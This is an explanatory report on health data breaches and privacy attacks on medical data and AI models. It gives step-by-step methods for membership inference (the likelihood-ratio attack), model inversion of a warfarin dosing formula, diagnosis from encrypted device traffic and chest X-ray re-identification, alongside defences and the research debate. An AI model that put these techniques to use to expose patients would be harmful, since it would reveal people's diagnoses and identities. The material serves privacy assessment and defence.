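Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit, counted 4,080 breaches across all industries in the notices that authorities shared in 2025, affecting at least 375 million people. More than half of them, 192.7 million, were victims of a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a health company that processes insurance claims. The attack happened in February 2024, but the final count of victims came twenty months later. The 2025 total therefore depends more on when companies finish counting victims than on how much data thieves stole that year.

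The official figures for 2024 are a better baseline for health data alone. HHS reported to Congress that hacking and other IT incidents made up 81% of that year's large breaches and affected 241,582,022 people. Excluding the Change Healthcare breach leaves about 49 million.

There is no final total for 2026 yet, but reports published during the year give some idea of the scale. Breaches at the three device makers affected about 12.2 million people, and the one at Aesto affected 9.5 million. Baylor Genetics, a testing laboratory, reported 2.8 million. The count for Oracle Health, an electronic health records supplier, reached nearly 20 million, and Kovacs (2026) notes in *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* that earlier filings had suggested far fewer. These add up to about 44 million, but the sum mixes years, since the Aesto theft happened in 2025, and it counts anyone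 caught in two breaches twice.

Small breaches are mostly missing from such figures. HHS's *Breach Portal* mainly lists breaches that affect 500 or more people, so it would not show a case where an employee looked up one neighbour's psychiatric record. Many consumer wearables and health apps are not covered by the health privacy law behind the portal, although other rules may require their makers to report a breach. Unnoticed thefts are missing too. An open image server may keep no useful record of who connected to it, so its owner could honestly report no breach for years.

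### Controls that match the theft

The best protection for an image server is to take it off the public internet. Yaben and colleagues found no server with an operational need to be there, since most PACS products already let doctors view scans through a web page with a login. If a radiologist outside the hospital needs a direct DICOM connection, a virtual private network (VPN) can check who they are before they reach the server. Hospitals should then turn on the encryption and identity checks that DICOM already offers.

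Yaben and colleagues also recommend encrypting stored scans, which helps if someone steals a disk or copies a backup. Encryption would do little to protect a server that accepts every request, because such a server normally decrypts a scan before sending it. Installing updates closes known flaws, but a fully updated server is still open if it has no password.

Hospitals can protect bedside monitors and other devices that are hard to patch by putting them on a separate section of the network that reaches only the central station. A Contec monitor on such a network could not send readings to an outside address. Claroty recommends this separation for hospitals that keep using the monitor's network features. Separation also makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one device to reach the PACS.

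None of this would have helped iRhythm's patients, because the company and its suppliers already had the data. Encrypting stored data probably wouldn't have helped much either, since an application decrypts records for anyone who logs in successfully. A login that an employee cannot give away over the phone might have helped. A physical security key works only with the genuine website, so a caller who obtains the password still can't sign in. Help desks need protection too, because a caller who persuades staff to register a new key can sign in without the employee's key. Staff can hang up and call the employee back on a number they already have.

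Companies can also limit the harm a thief can do with a stolen account. Few employees ever need to download millions of patients' details, so a cap on bulk downloads, or an alarm triggered by them, would cost little and could reduce a theft of eight million records to a few thousand. Deleting details that billing no longer requires protects former patients. Storing serial numbers apart from names would preserve some of the protection that pseudonymisation is supposed to give recordings.

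Markovic reports that Boston Scientific is adding monitoring, tighter access controls and more security training. The training is probably the least valuable of the three, because a caller can keep trying until one employee makes a mistake.

### US law on devices and health records

Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies that seek FDA authorisation for a new connected device to show how they will find and fix security flaws. They must also provide updates and list the device's software components, which makes it easier to tell which products are affected when someone finds a flaw in a shared component. The law applies to new applications, so a monitor that the FDA authorised earlier can stay in use without meeting these requirements, unless the maker changes it enough to need a new authorisation. Hospitals keep equipment for a long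 time, so older devices will remain in use for many years.

The device law would have done little about the thefts of 2026, because it covers devices and the systems they depend on, and the iRhythm and Boston Scientific thieves got into business software. The HIPAA Security Rule is more relevant. It requires US hospitals, insurers and other healthcare organisations that handle electronic health records, as well as their contractors, to assess their risks, control access and track what users do. The rule is flexible about methods. For example, an organisation may go without encryption if it documents why encryption is not reasonable in its case and adopts a suitable alternative.

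The flexible approach has not worked especially well. When HHS investigated 2024 breaches, it found that organisations needed to improve their risk analysis, risk management, activity reviews, audit controls and authentication. These are basic duties under the existing rule, so part of the problem is that organisations don't follow it.

At the end of 2024, HHS proposed a stricter version. It would make encryption and multi-factor authentication (a password plus another proof of identity) compulsory with few exceptions, and would require organisations to divide their networks into separate sections. According to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, HHS was still working on the proposal through 2025 and 2026. Hospitals and their contractors do not have to follow the new requirements unless HHS publishes a final rule and its compliance date passes.

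ComplianceHub expects regulators to ask whether iRhythm enforced multi-factor authentication on the applications the thieves accessed. If it did not, the stricter rule might have prevented the breach. But a rule that accepts login codes would have made little difference if the thieves got around multi-factor authentication that was already in place, perhaps by getting an employee to read out a code.

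## Finding out whether a patient's data trained a model

In a membership inference attack, the attacker sends a patient's record to a diagnostic model, as any user might, and judges from the scores whether that record was in the training data. This matters most when membership itself is private, as with a model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so learning that a patient's record was included reveals the patient's diagnosis.

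In this example, the answer reveals more than the record, because routine blood results may not show that a person has cancer. A thief with those results from a stolen laboratory file would have to query the model to learn the diagnosis. A negative answer reveals little, because most people with cancer never contributed data to any particular model.

Federated learning doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs the finished model.

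### The likelihood-ratio attack, step by step

Models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on, so the simplest attack treats every record that scores above a single confidence cut-off as training data. But some records, such as clear, normal chest X-rays, are easy for any model and will score high whether or not they were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the simple attack on a model that classifies everyday photos. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photos it rated most likely to be training data.

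Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, gives each record its own baseline:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains a set of reference models on random samples of it. Half of the samples include the patient's record and half leave it out.
2. The attacker runs the record through every reference model and notes how much confidence each one gives to the correct label.
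3. The attacker converts each confidence *p* to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fits two bell curves: one to the models trained with the record ("in") and one to the models trained without it ("out").
4. The attacker sends the record to the target model and converts its confidence in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio is above 1, membership is the likelier explanation.

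Step 3 converts confidences to logits because raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, where a bell curve fits them badly. Confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 differ by only 0.08, but their logits are 2.3 and 4.6.

Suppose the "in" logits average 3.0 (a confidence of about 95%) and the "out" logits average 1.0 (about 73%), both with a variance of 1. If the target model returns 94%, the logit is 2.75, and the "in" curve is about 4.5 times as high there as the "out" curve. An attacker who picks the likelier hypothesis would call this patient a member, but one who wants to avoid false alarms would require a much higher ratio.

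Training the reference models takes most of the computation, and Carlini and colleagues used up to 256 of them. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses only "out" models, which are trained without the target record. The attacker can train these before choosing whose record to test. This version flags the record if the target model's confidence is much higher than expected from a model that never trained on it. At one false alarm per thousand non-members, it caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

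### A score for each record

Researchers used to grade these attacks by their average success, which can hide serious harm to a small group. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the second is useless to an attacker, while the first reveals with certainty whether the data of one person in a thousand trained the model.

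Knolle and colleagues instead work out a separate AUC for each record. They train many versions of the target model, some with the record and some without it, collect the logits of the confidence each version gives to the correct label, and calculate:

AUC = Φ((mean in − mean out) / √(variance in + variance out))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record gives a more confident prediction for it than a model trained without it.

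With variances of 1 and means of 3.0 and 1.0, the formula gives Φ(2 / √2), or about 0.92, so an attacker could usually tell whether this patient's record was used. For a second patient, with means of 1.1 and 1.0, it gives about 0.53, which is barely better than a coin toss. Including that patient's record raises the model's typical confidence only from 73% to 75%, a difference much smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

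### Seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues applied this measure to seven sets of real patient data. The last column of the table shows how well the models performed their medical tasks on new patients.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions | 0.85 |
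| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.94 |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the retina | 28,542 | Eye disease and its severity | 0.82 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photos | Unknown | Whether a skin condition is a benign growth, a malignant one or neither | 0.87 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | 18,869 | Five broad heart findings | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.82 |

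For each dataset, the team trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so any given record was in the training data of about 100 models. The networks were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the images were only 64 pixels square. The team took standard precautions against overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns. Overfitting makes membership attacks much easier, so testing overfitted models would have exaggerated the risk.

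Many patients had several records in a dataset. Identifying any one of them as training data reveals that the patient's data was used, so Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. Taking the highest score picks up some chance variation, but not enough to explain scores close to 1. With 100 models on each side, the score of a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04, so a woman with 18 mammograms could score about 0.57 by chance.

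Across all seven datasets, the average attack did hardly better than guessing, but a small group of patients was highly exposed. Other researchers have found the same pattern outside medicine. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the attack could wrongly flag only one in a thousand non-members. It identified 4% of members on average, but for one record it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

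How many patients are exposed depends heavily on the model. Knolle and colleagues count an AUC of 0.95 or higher as near-perfect success. On the skin photos, they treated each image as a separate patient and compared four networks:

| Network | Share of patients at 0.95 or higher |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | None |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
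| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

In this dataset, one in 10,000 is one or two photos, and one in 10 is more than 1,600. The last network was also much better at diagnosis, so a developer would have a good reason to choose it. Size may not be the only cause, because the image resolution also changed, the last network had already learned from more than 14 million ordinary photos, and the team kept the training settings they had tuned for the small network. The larger models also exposed more patients on CheXpert, though fewer than on the skin photos. The transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks on CheXpert, so a hospital that picked a transformer would take on more risk and get a poorer model.

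The scores are probably somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues point out that when researchers draw every training set from the same fixed pool of records, the models vary less than they would if each had trained on new patients. This makes the variances in the formula too small and the AUC too large. If each model trains on half of the pool, as here, the measured variance may be only about half of the true one. In the worked example, doubling both variances lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84. A score of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, and one of 0.999 to about 0.99. This is the largest correction the argument supports, because some of the variation comes from the random starting point of training and doesn't depend on the pool. The most exposed patients would still be exposed, but fewer would have near-perfect scores.

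### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues took the most exposed 1% of records in a dataset and compared them with the dataset as a whole.

| Dataset | Group | Share of the most exposed records, relative to its share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
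| Mammograms | Benign finding | 1.6 times |
| Emergency visits | Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) | 2.3 times |
| Emergency visits | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency visits | Cancer diagnosis | 1.2 times |

The mammogram models learned only to predict breast density, from labels that contained no information about tumours. Women with a suspicious finding were still the most over-represented group in the table, presumably because their images look unusual.

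A model can learn what a normal mammogram looks like from thousands of examples, so removing one from the training data barely changes the model. If only a handful of images resemble a patient's, the model has to rely on that patient's own image to classify it correctly, and its confidence drops noticeably if that image is left out of training. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model has to memorise some rare cases to perform well on similar patients later. If that is right, some of the leakage comes from the same learning that makes the model useful for people with rare diseases.

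Group size explains only part of the pattern. Most of the strongly over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but the correlation between size and exposure was weak to moderate. The figures also describe only the most exposed records. A typical Medicaid patient in the emergency data may face almost no risk, even though Medicaid patients are more than twice as common among those records as in the whole dataset.

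### Attacks on public X-ray models

The 200 models per dataset were used to measure risk, and an attacker would not need to train them all. To test an attack that needs little computing power, Knolle and colleagues took two chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from the free software library TorchXRayVision. They used RMIA, a newer likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one or two reference models because it also compares the patient's record with other people's records. Their single reference model came already trained from the same library, so they did not train any models themselves, and the attack can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

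The attack was tested on 25,000 X-rays from each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For the CheXpert model, the CheXpert images counted as members and the MIMIC-CXR images as non-members. These labels were reversed for the MIMIC-CXR model. The attack had an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures are hard to interpret because all the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from another. A model may be more confident about X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, even those it never trained on. The attack could then score above 0.5 partly by telling the hospitals apart. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and reasonably argue that a real attacker would face one too. But finding out whether a particular Stanford patient is in the Stanford data requires an attack that can distinguish between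 Stanford patients, which this test doesn't measure.

### Attacks with part of a record

An attacker may have only part of a patient's record. A full hospital ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Knolle and colleagues blanked out every lead except lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms and is roughly what a smartwatch records. For emergency visits, they kept only 20 facts that an outsider might learn, such as age, sex, main complaint, temperature and blood pressure. The attack weakened in both cases, but some patients still had high scores.

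The lead I signal in the ECG result came from the same ten-second recording that had trained the model. A trace from the patient's smartwatch on another day would probably be much weaker evidence, so the result doesn't mean that a smartwatch trace is enough.

An attacker who has only part of a record but has white-box access to the model, including its parameters, can try to fill in the rest. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adjusts the missing values to minimize the model's error, then checks whether the completed record looks realistic. It tends to look more realistic if the known part came from a training record. With 40% of each record missing, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.6 on a set of everyday photos, which is modest for an attack that needs this much access.

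### Removing names does not prevent the attack

Hospitals often remove names, dates and other identifying details from records before using them for research. *De-identification is not enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects patients from membership inference. The target model read de-identified hospital discharge notes and assigned codes from the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes. An attacker who has a patient's original note can remove the same kinds of details and send the rest to the model. The remaining text is still a long and distinctive account of one person's illness.

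With 8,066 training notes, the attack had an AUC of 0.79. The share of members it identified was 47 percentage points higher than the share of non-members it wrongly flagged. Shortening the notes from 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,500 reduced this gap to 39 points but also made the model worse at coding.

Sarkar and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write synthetic notes from key phrases in the real ones, and trained the coding model on those. When the attack was used to identify patients whose real notes had supplied the phrases, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on the same number of real notes. Synthetic notes that preserve most of the medical content apparently give patients little extra protection from this attack.

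The tests assumed a very well-informed attacker. The attack software learned to recognise notes in the training data from the target model's own scores, using notes already labelled as in or out of that data. A real attacker would have to build an imitation of the model and train the software on its scores instead. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an outsider should expect.

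### Why base rates matter

Even an accurate attack can produce mostly false accusations if few of the people it tests are members. Suppose an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them helped to train a model. The attack catches half of the members, so it flags 500 of them correctly. How many of its flags are right depends on the false-positive rate, the share of the 99,000 non-members it wrongly flags:

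| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 500 | About 10 | 98% |

This is why researchers now report how many members an attack catches at a very low false-positive rate. An average AUC of 0.61, as in the test on the public CheXpert model, looks much less threatening by this standard. If the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, an attack with that AUC would catch only about 27 of the 1,000 members at a 1% false-positive rate. It would also flag 990 non-members, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

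The same arithmetic applies to a single patient. The ratio of 4.5 in the earlier example would raise the estimated probability that the patient's data was used in training from 1% to only about 4%.

However, attackers often start with more than a 1% suspicion. Someone who knows that a colleague attended the hospital that supplied the data might put the chance of membership at 10%. An attack that identifies half of the members at a 1% false-positive rate would then be right about 85% of the time when it flagged the colleague. Even a 34% chance that someone has cancer could give a journalist or a suspicious employer a reason to investigate further.

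### How serious are these attacks?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues against taking these attacks very seriously. It sets five conditions for a real threat and checks whether 13 well-known attacks meet them, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Some of the original papers left out the figures needed, so the totals differ.

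| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer reveals something sensitive | The training data covers a whole population, and people who match on the known facts don't differ on the secret one | No dataset covered a whole population |
| The model is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data | 10 of 37 |
| The model is good enough to use | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 |
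| The attack is reliable | At least 95% of flags are right when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | It avoids a high computing cost, for example from training several extra models | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions. The first condition is based on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, an attacker can't be sure that a match is the person they are looking for, because someone else may share the same known facts. If the data covers the whole population, everyone's membership is already known.

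This argument is good when the attacker knows only a person's age, sex and postcode, but much weaker when the attacker has the person's chest X-ray or ECG, which nobody else shares. In the cancer example, where everyone in the training data had cancer, one confirmed match reveals that person's diagnosis, even if the data includes only one cancer patient in a thousand. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can be sensitive when all the members share a confidential fact.

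The complaint about poor target models is stronger. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) separately retested the original likelihood-ratio attack on a model that classifies everyday photos. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 10.3% of members when the model was overfitted. Better training methods cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on other photos cut it to 0.5%. Both changes also made the model more accurate.

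Knolle and colleagues' study, published three months after the review, addresses part of this complaint. Their models came within a few percentage points of published results and were trained with steps to prevent overfitting, yet some patients were still highly exposed. Their skin-photo results also suggest that starting from a pre-trained model doesn't reliably protect patients, because the network pre-trained on 14 million photos exposed the most patients. The retest measured average success, which could fall substantially without reducing the risk to the few people whose records stand out.

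Cost is less of an obstacle to these attacks than it used to be. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, with well over a thousand models, would take about 900 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Renting that time would probably cost a few thousand dollars at most, and an attacker interested in one model would need only a fraction of it. Attackers also need less expertise now, since Eniolade found that AI agents can write and run a simple membership test for less than a dollar. Getting the patient's record and suitable reference data is still hard.

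In their retest, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the same attack 12 times with different random starting points. Any two runs agreed on about half of the records that either flagged, but only 7.6% of all flagged records appeared in all 12. They conclude that one run can't reliably identify the vulnerable people, although its overall ranking from most to least exposed was fairly stable.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found similar disagreement between attacks but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If different attacks identify different members, a hospital that tests its model with only one attack will miss people whom another would expose. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, they identified five times as many members of a photo dataset by combining several attacks as they did with the best single attack.

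Both conclusions can be right, because unstable results make an accusation against one person less credible and a clean test less reassuring. The instability matters less for the patients at the top of Knolle's range. Their scores come from about 200 separately trained models, so a patient with an AUC near 1 stood out in nearly all of the models trained on their record. Retraining the same kind of model would probably not hide that patient.

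No published result yet shows an attack that needs few resources and confidently identifies a named patient in the training data of a model already in clinical use. The public X-ray test needed few resources but was weak on average, while the near-perfect scores came from models the researchers had trained themselves.

Researchers disagree about what hospitals should give up to prevent such attacks. Jebreel and colleagues warn that even a 1% loss of accuracy can have serious consequences in healthcare, especially for rare diseases, and they advise against strong defences unless the training data meets their first condition. For models that prove vulnerable, Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls or a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which lowered the risk in their tests. Jebreel and colleagues seem to have the better case for a small chest X-ray model trained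 on a general hospital population. Their advice looks risky for a large model trained only on patients with a rare cancer, because membership in the training data reveals the diagnosis and unusual records are the easiest to identify.

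## Inferring undisclosed traits and identity from health data

In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact that a patient has not disclosed. The attacker starts with only part of the patient's record or a scan without a name, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has the record. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for three different attacks: filling in a missing field using a trained model, reading a trait such as age or race from a scan or heart trace, and guessing a diagnosis from a medical device's encrypted traffic. A related attack, re-identification, links unnamed data to a named person.

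### Filling in a missing field

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but one patient may need ten times the dose of another. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose a patient needs, so researchers have developed formulas that predict it from these genes and facts such as age and weight. They often publish the formula but keep the patients' data private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an attacker could run such a formula backwards to infer a patient's genes.

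Their attacker has black-box access to the formula and knows the patient's age, race, height, weight and settled warfarin dose. The attacker also knows how common each genetic variant is and how large the formula's errors tend to be. The attack has four steps:

1. List every combination of the missing facts that fits what the attacker knows.
2. Run each combination through the formula and note the predicted dose.
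3. Weight each combination by the chance of seeing the patient's real dose given that prediction, multiplied by how common each of its values is.
4. Add up the weights for each genetic variant and pick the variant with the highest total.

A person has two copies of VKORC1, each of type A or type G, so the possible pairs are GG, AG and AA. Suppose the formula predicts that a man needs 6 mg a day if he has GG, 4.5 mg if he has AG and 3 mg if he has AA, with a standard error of 1.5 mg. He actually takes 3 mg. If 36% of people have GG, 34% have AG and 30% have AA, the attack gives a 54% chance that he has AA, even though AA is the rarest pair.

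The real formula was a simple linear one derived from the data of 2,644 patients. The attack guessed the VKORC1 pair correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common pair. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time.

The 22-point gain for VKORC1 is not clear evidence of a leak from the formula, because the 36% baseline ignores everything the attacker knew about the patient, and a patient's dose is evidence about the gene even without the formula. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model directly on patients' data to predict VKORC1, and it was about five points more accurate than the attack. Anyone with enough data of that kind would have little use for the dosing formula. *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attribute inference from published statistics, notes that the link between gene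 and dose has led researchers to question how much leakage the warfarin study proved.

### How much of the inference comes from the model?

An attacker can infer some undisclosed traits without a model by using known patterns to fill gaps in the data. Statisticians call this imputation, and survey researchers have studied it since the 1970s. Suppose 10% of adults have a condition. An attacker who knows a patient's age and sex can raise the estimated probability that the patient has it to 40%, and querying a hospital's model raises it to 45%. Of this 35-point increase, 30 points come from imputation and only five are a leak from the model.

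Even those five points may come from what the model reveals about similar people, not from the patient's own record. Researchers can check this by also attacking patients whose data was not used to train the model. In the warfarin study, the attack was about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so being in that data seems to explain only a small part of the gain. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) uses another check for models that fill gaps in recordings made over time. It trains a second model with the same design and settings on different data, and treats anything the target model infers better than the second model as a sign of memorisation.

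Leaving out such comparisons can produce false alarms. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack on US census statistics that showed no vulnerability when compared with assigning people the majority race or ethnicity.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested the objection on Texas hospital records in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*. They trained a neural network on the records of 50,000 patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures each had undergone. About 28% of patients were Hispanic. The attacker knew each patient's other details but not whether they were Hispanic, and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. The table gives the share of correct picks. Both attacks on the model also use imputation.

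| Complete records of other patients that the attacker has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no real difference. With 50, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, but an attacker with the model's parameters was still right half the time. The white-box attack works by finding the ten units in the network whose outputs rise most consistently for Hispanic patients, then reading those units for each new patient. On average, the attack rated 76 patients very likely to be Hispanic when imputation rated them unlikely, and 39 of them were Hispanic.

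The model can therefore substitute for data that the attacker doesn't have. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found something similar across occupational groups. Attacks on the model beat imputation from a mismatched dataset in three of the five most vulnerable groups, but in two of those three, imputation from perfectly matched data did about as well as the attacks. This should worry a rare-disease clinic more than a general hospital, because an outsider will struggle to find data on comparable patients elsewhere.

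Refusing to contribute data offers little protection, because the attack in Texas exploited patterns that also hold for patients outside the training data. Jayaraman and Evans found that removing the most exposed patients and retraining the model did not solve the problem, and neither did differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record. Fredrikson and colleagues hid VKORC1 with a strict form of differential privacy, but the noise also made the doses less accurate. In simulated trials, it raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with the standard practice of starting everyone on the same dose. The formula relies on the link between gene and dose, so it's hard to hide the gene and keep the formula useful.

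An attacker may also use property inference to learn something about the training data as a whole that is unrelated to the model's task, such as the share of a clinic's patients who belong to one ethnic group. A hospital in a federated learning project might use this method to learn about a competitor's patients without identifying any of them.

### Reading traits from scans and heart traces

An attacker can infer many traits from the health data itself, without access to anyone's diagnostic model. The attacker can download public scans labeled with patients' age, sex or race, train a classifier on them, and run it on the target's scan.

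*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that AI can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) extends trait prediction to tissue slides, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) extends it to embeddings of chest X-rays. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model calculates from an image and that other programs can use in place of the image.

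| Data | Trait | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Race | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | Race | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammograms | Race | 0.81 |
| Tissue slides, average across organs | Sex | 0.83 |
| Tissue slides, average across organs | Age group | 0.73 |
| Tissue slides, average across organs | Race | 0.66 |
| Chest X-ray embeddings (RAD-DINO model) | Sex | 1.00 |
| Chest X-ray embeddings (RAD-DINO model) | Age group | 0.90 |
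| Chest X-ray embeddings (RAD-DINO model) | Race | 0.78 |

The averages for tissue slides combine very different results. The AUC for sex was 0.97 on stomach tissue but only 0.59 on pancreas tissue. The embedding results may be slightly high because they come from CheXpert, a dataset that was also part of RAD-DINO's training data. On X-rays from another source, the AUC was still 1.00 for sex and 0.87 for age.

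It's still not clear how the models recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with an AUC of only about 0.65. Hiding any one part of the X-ray made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

Age, sex and race are usually in the patient's record and apparent to many people who know the patient. Facts about health are more sensitive. Gichoya and colleagues cite studies that predicted high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. If a patient tells a life insurer that they don't smoke, a retinal photograph taken for another reason could cast doubt on that claim.

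Heart traces also contain information the doctor was not looking for. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic have trained networks to estimate age and sex from an ordinary ECG, and to recognise people with atrial fibrillation from traces recorded while their rhythm was normal. Wearables add weeks or months of data. For example, a lasting rise in resting heart rate can accompany an infection or a pregnancy, though it has many other causes, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

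A model can still encode a trait that has been deleted from its inputs, because other inputs may correlate with it. Healthy men and women, for example, have different normal ranges for some blood tests, and some blood conditions are much more common in certain ethnic groups. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) studied models that detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. It found that a simple attack on a model's embeddings, its internal numerical representations of the data, could easily recover patients' demographic details. A company that shares embeddings instead of scans may therefore be revealing this information without realising it.

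### Guessing a diagnosis from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a device sends, but not how much it sends, when, or to which address. An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi router can see all three. To learn what these patterns mean, an attacker can buy the same device, record its traffic in known situations and train a classifier on the sizes of the packets and the gaps between them.

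Sometimes the address a device contacts is enough to suggest a health condition. A phone that contacts a glucose sensor company's server every few minutes probably belongs to someone with diabetes. The timing of network traffic can also reveal habits. In 2017, Princeton researchers showed that encrypted traffic from a bedside sleep monitor revealed when its owner went to bed and got up.

A heart monitor might send a 200-byte status message every hour and upload a minute of ECG whenever it detects an irregular rhythm. At 200 two-byte measurements per second, each upload is about 24,000 bytes, so an observer who can't read the trace can still count the episodes from the size of the transmissions.

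Traffic padding hides the difference by adding meaningless data. If the monitor sent 24,000 bytes every hour whether or not anything had happened, every day would look the same. But it would send about 20 times as much data as an unpadded monitor would on a day with one episode, which drains the battery, and a warning could be delayed by up to an hour. That delay is too long for a monitor that detects dangerous rhythms. The monitor could instead send real warnings at once and add fake ones at random times, but this uses even more power. These estimates are for an imaginary device, and a real one could do better or worse.

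Traffic analysis can extract information from devices that patients wear and, as Zaman and colleagues point out, from the encrypted updates that participants exchange in federated learning.

### Matching two scans of the same person

To re-identify someone, an attacker usually needs one reference scan or recording that they know belongs to that person. It might come from a stolen file, an open image server or a disc the patient left unattended. The attacker then looks for the same person in a dataset without names and can link anything attached to the match, such as later diagnoses, to that person.

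Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network for this on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. It works as follows:

1. The researchers assemble pairs of X-rays, half showing the same patient twice and half showing two different patients.
2. Both images in a pair go through identical copies of a network, which turn each one into a set of numbers describing its features.
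3. Further layers compare the two sets and give a score for how likely the images are to show the same person.
4. Training adjusts the network until pairs from one patient score high and other pairs score low.
5. The attacker runs the reference X-ray against every image in the nameless dataset and looks at the highest scores.

The network had an AUC of 0.994 on patients it had not trained on. It relied mainly on anatomy, especially the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new diseases in the later image hardly affected its performance. A version of the network still recognised 86% of pairs of images taken twelve years apart.

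At the chosen cut-off, the best network recognised 92.9% of pairs from the same patient and wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs from different patients, or about 1.8%. That error rate is small for one comparison, but a search makes many comparisons and can return many false matches, so the results above don't mean that a match is 99% certain. The next table applies these rates to a pool that contains one X-ray of the target and one of each other patient.

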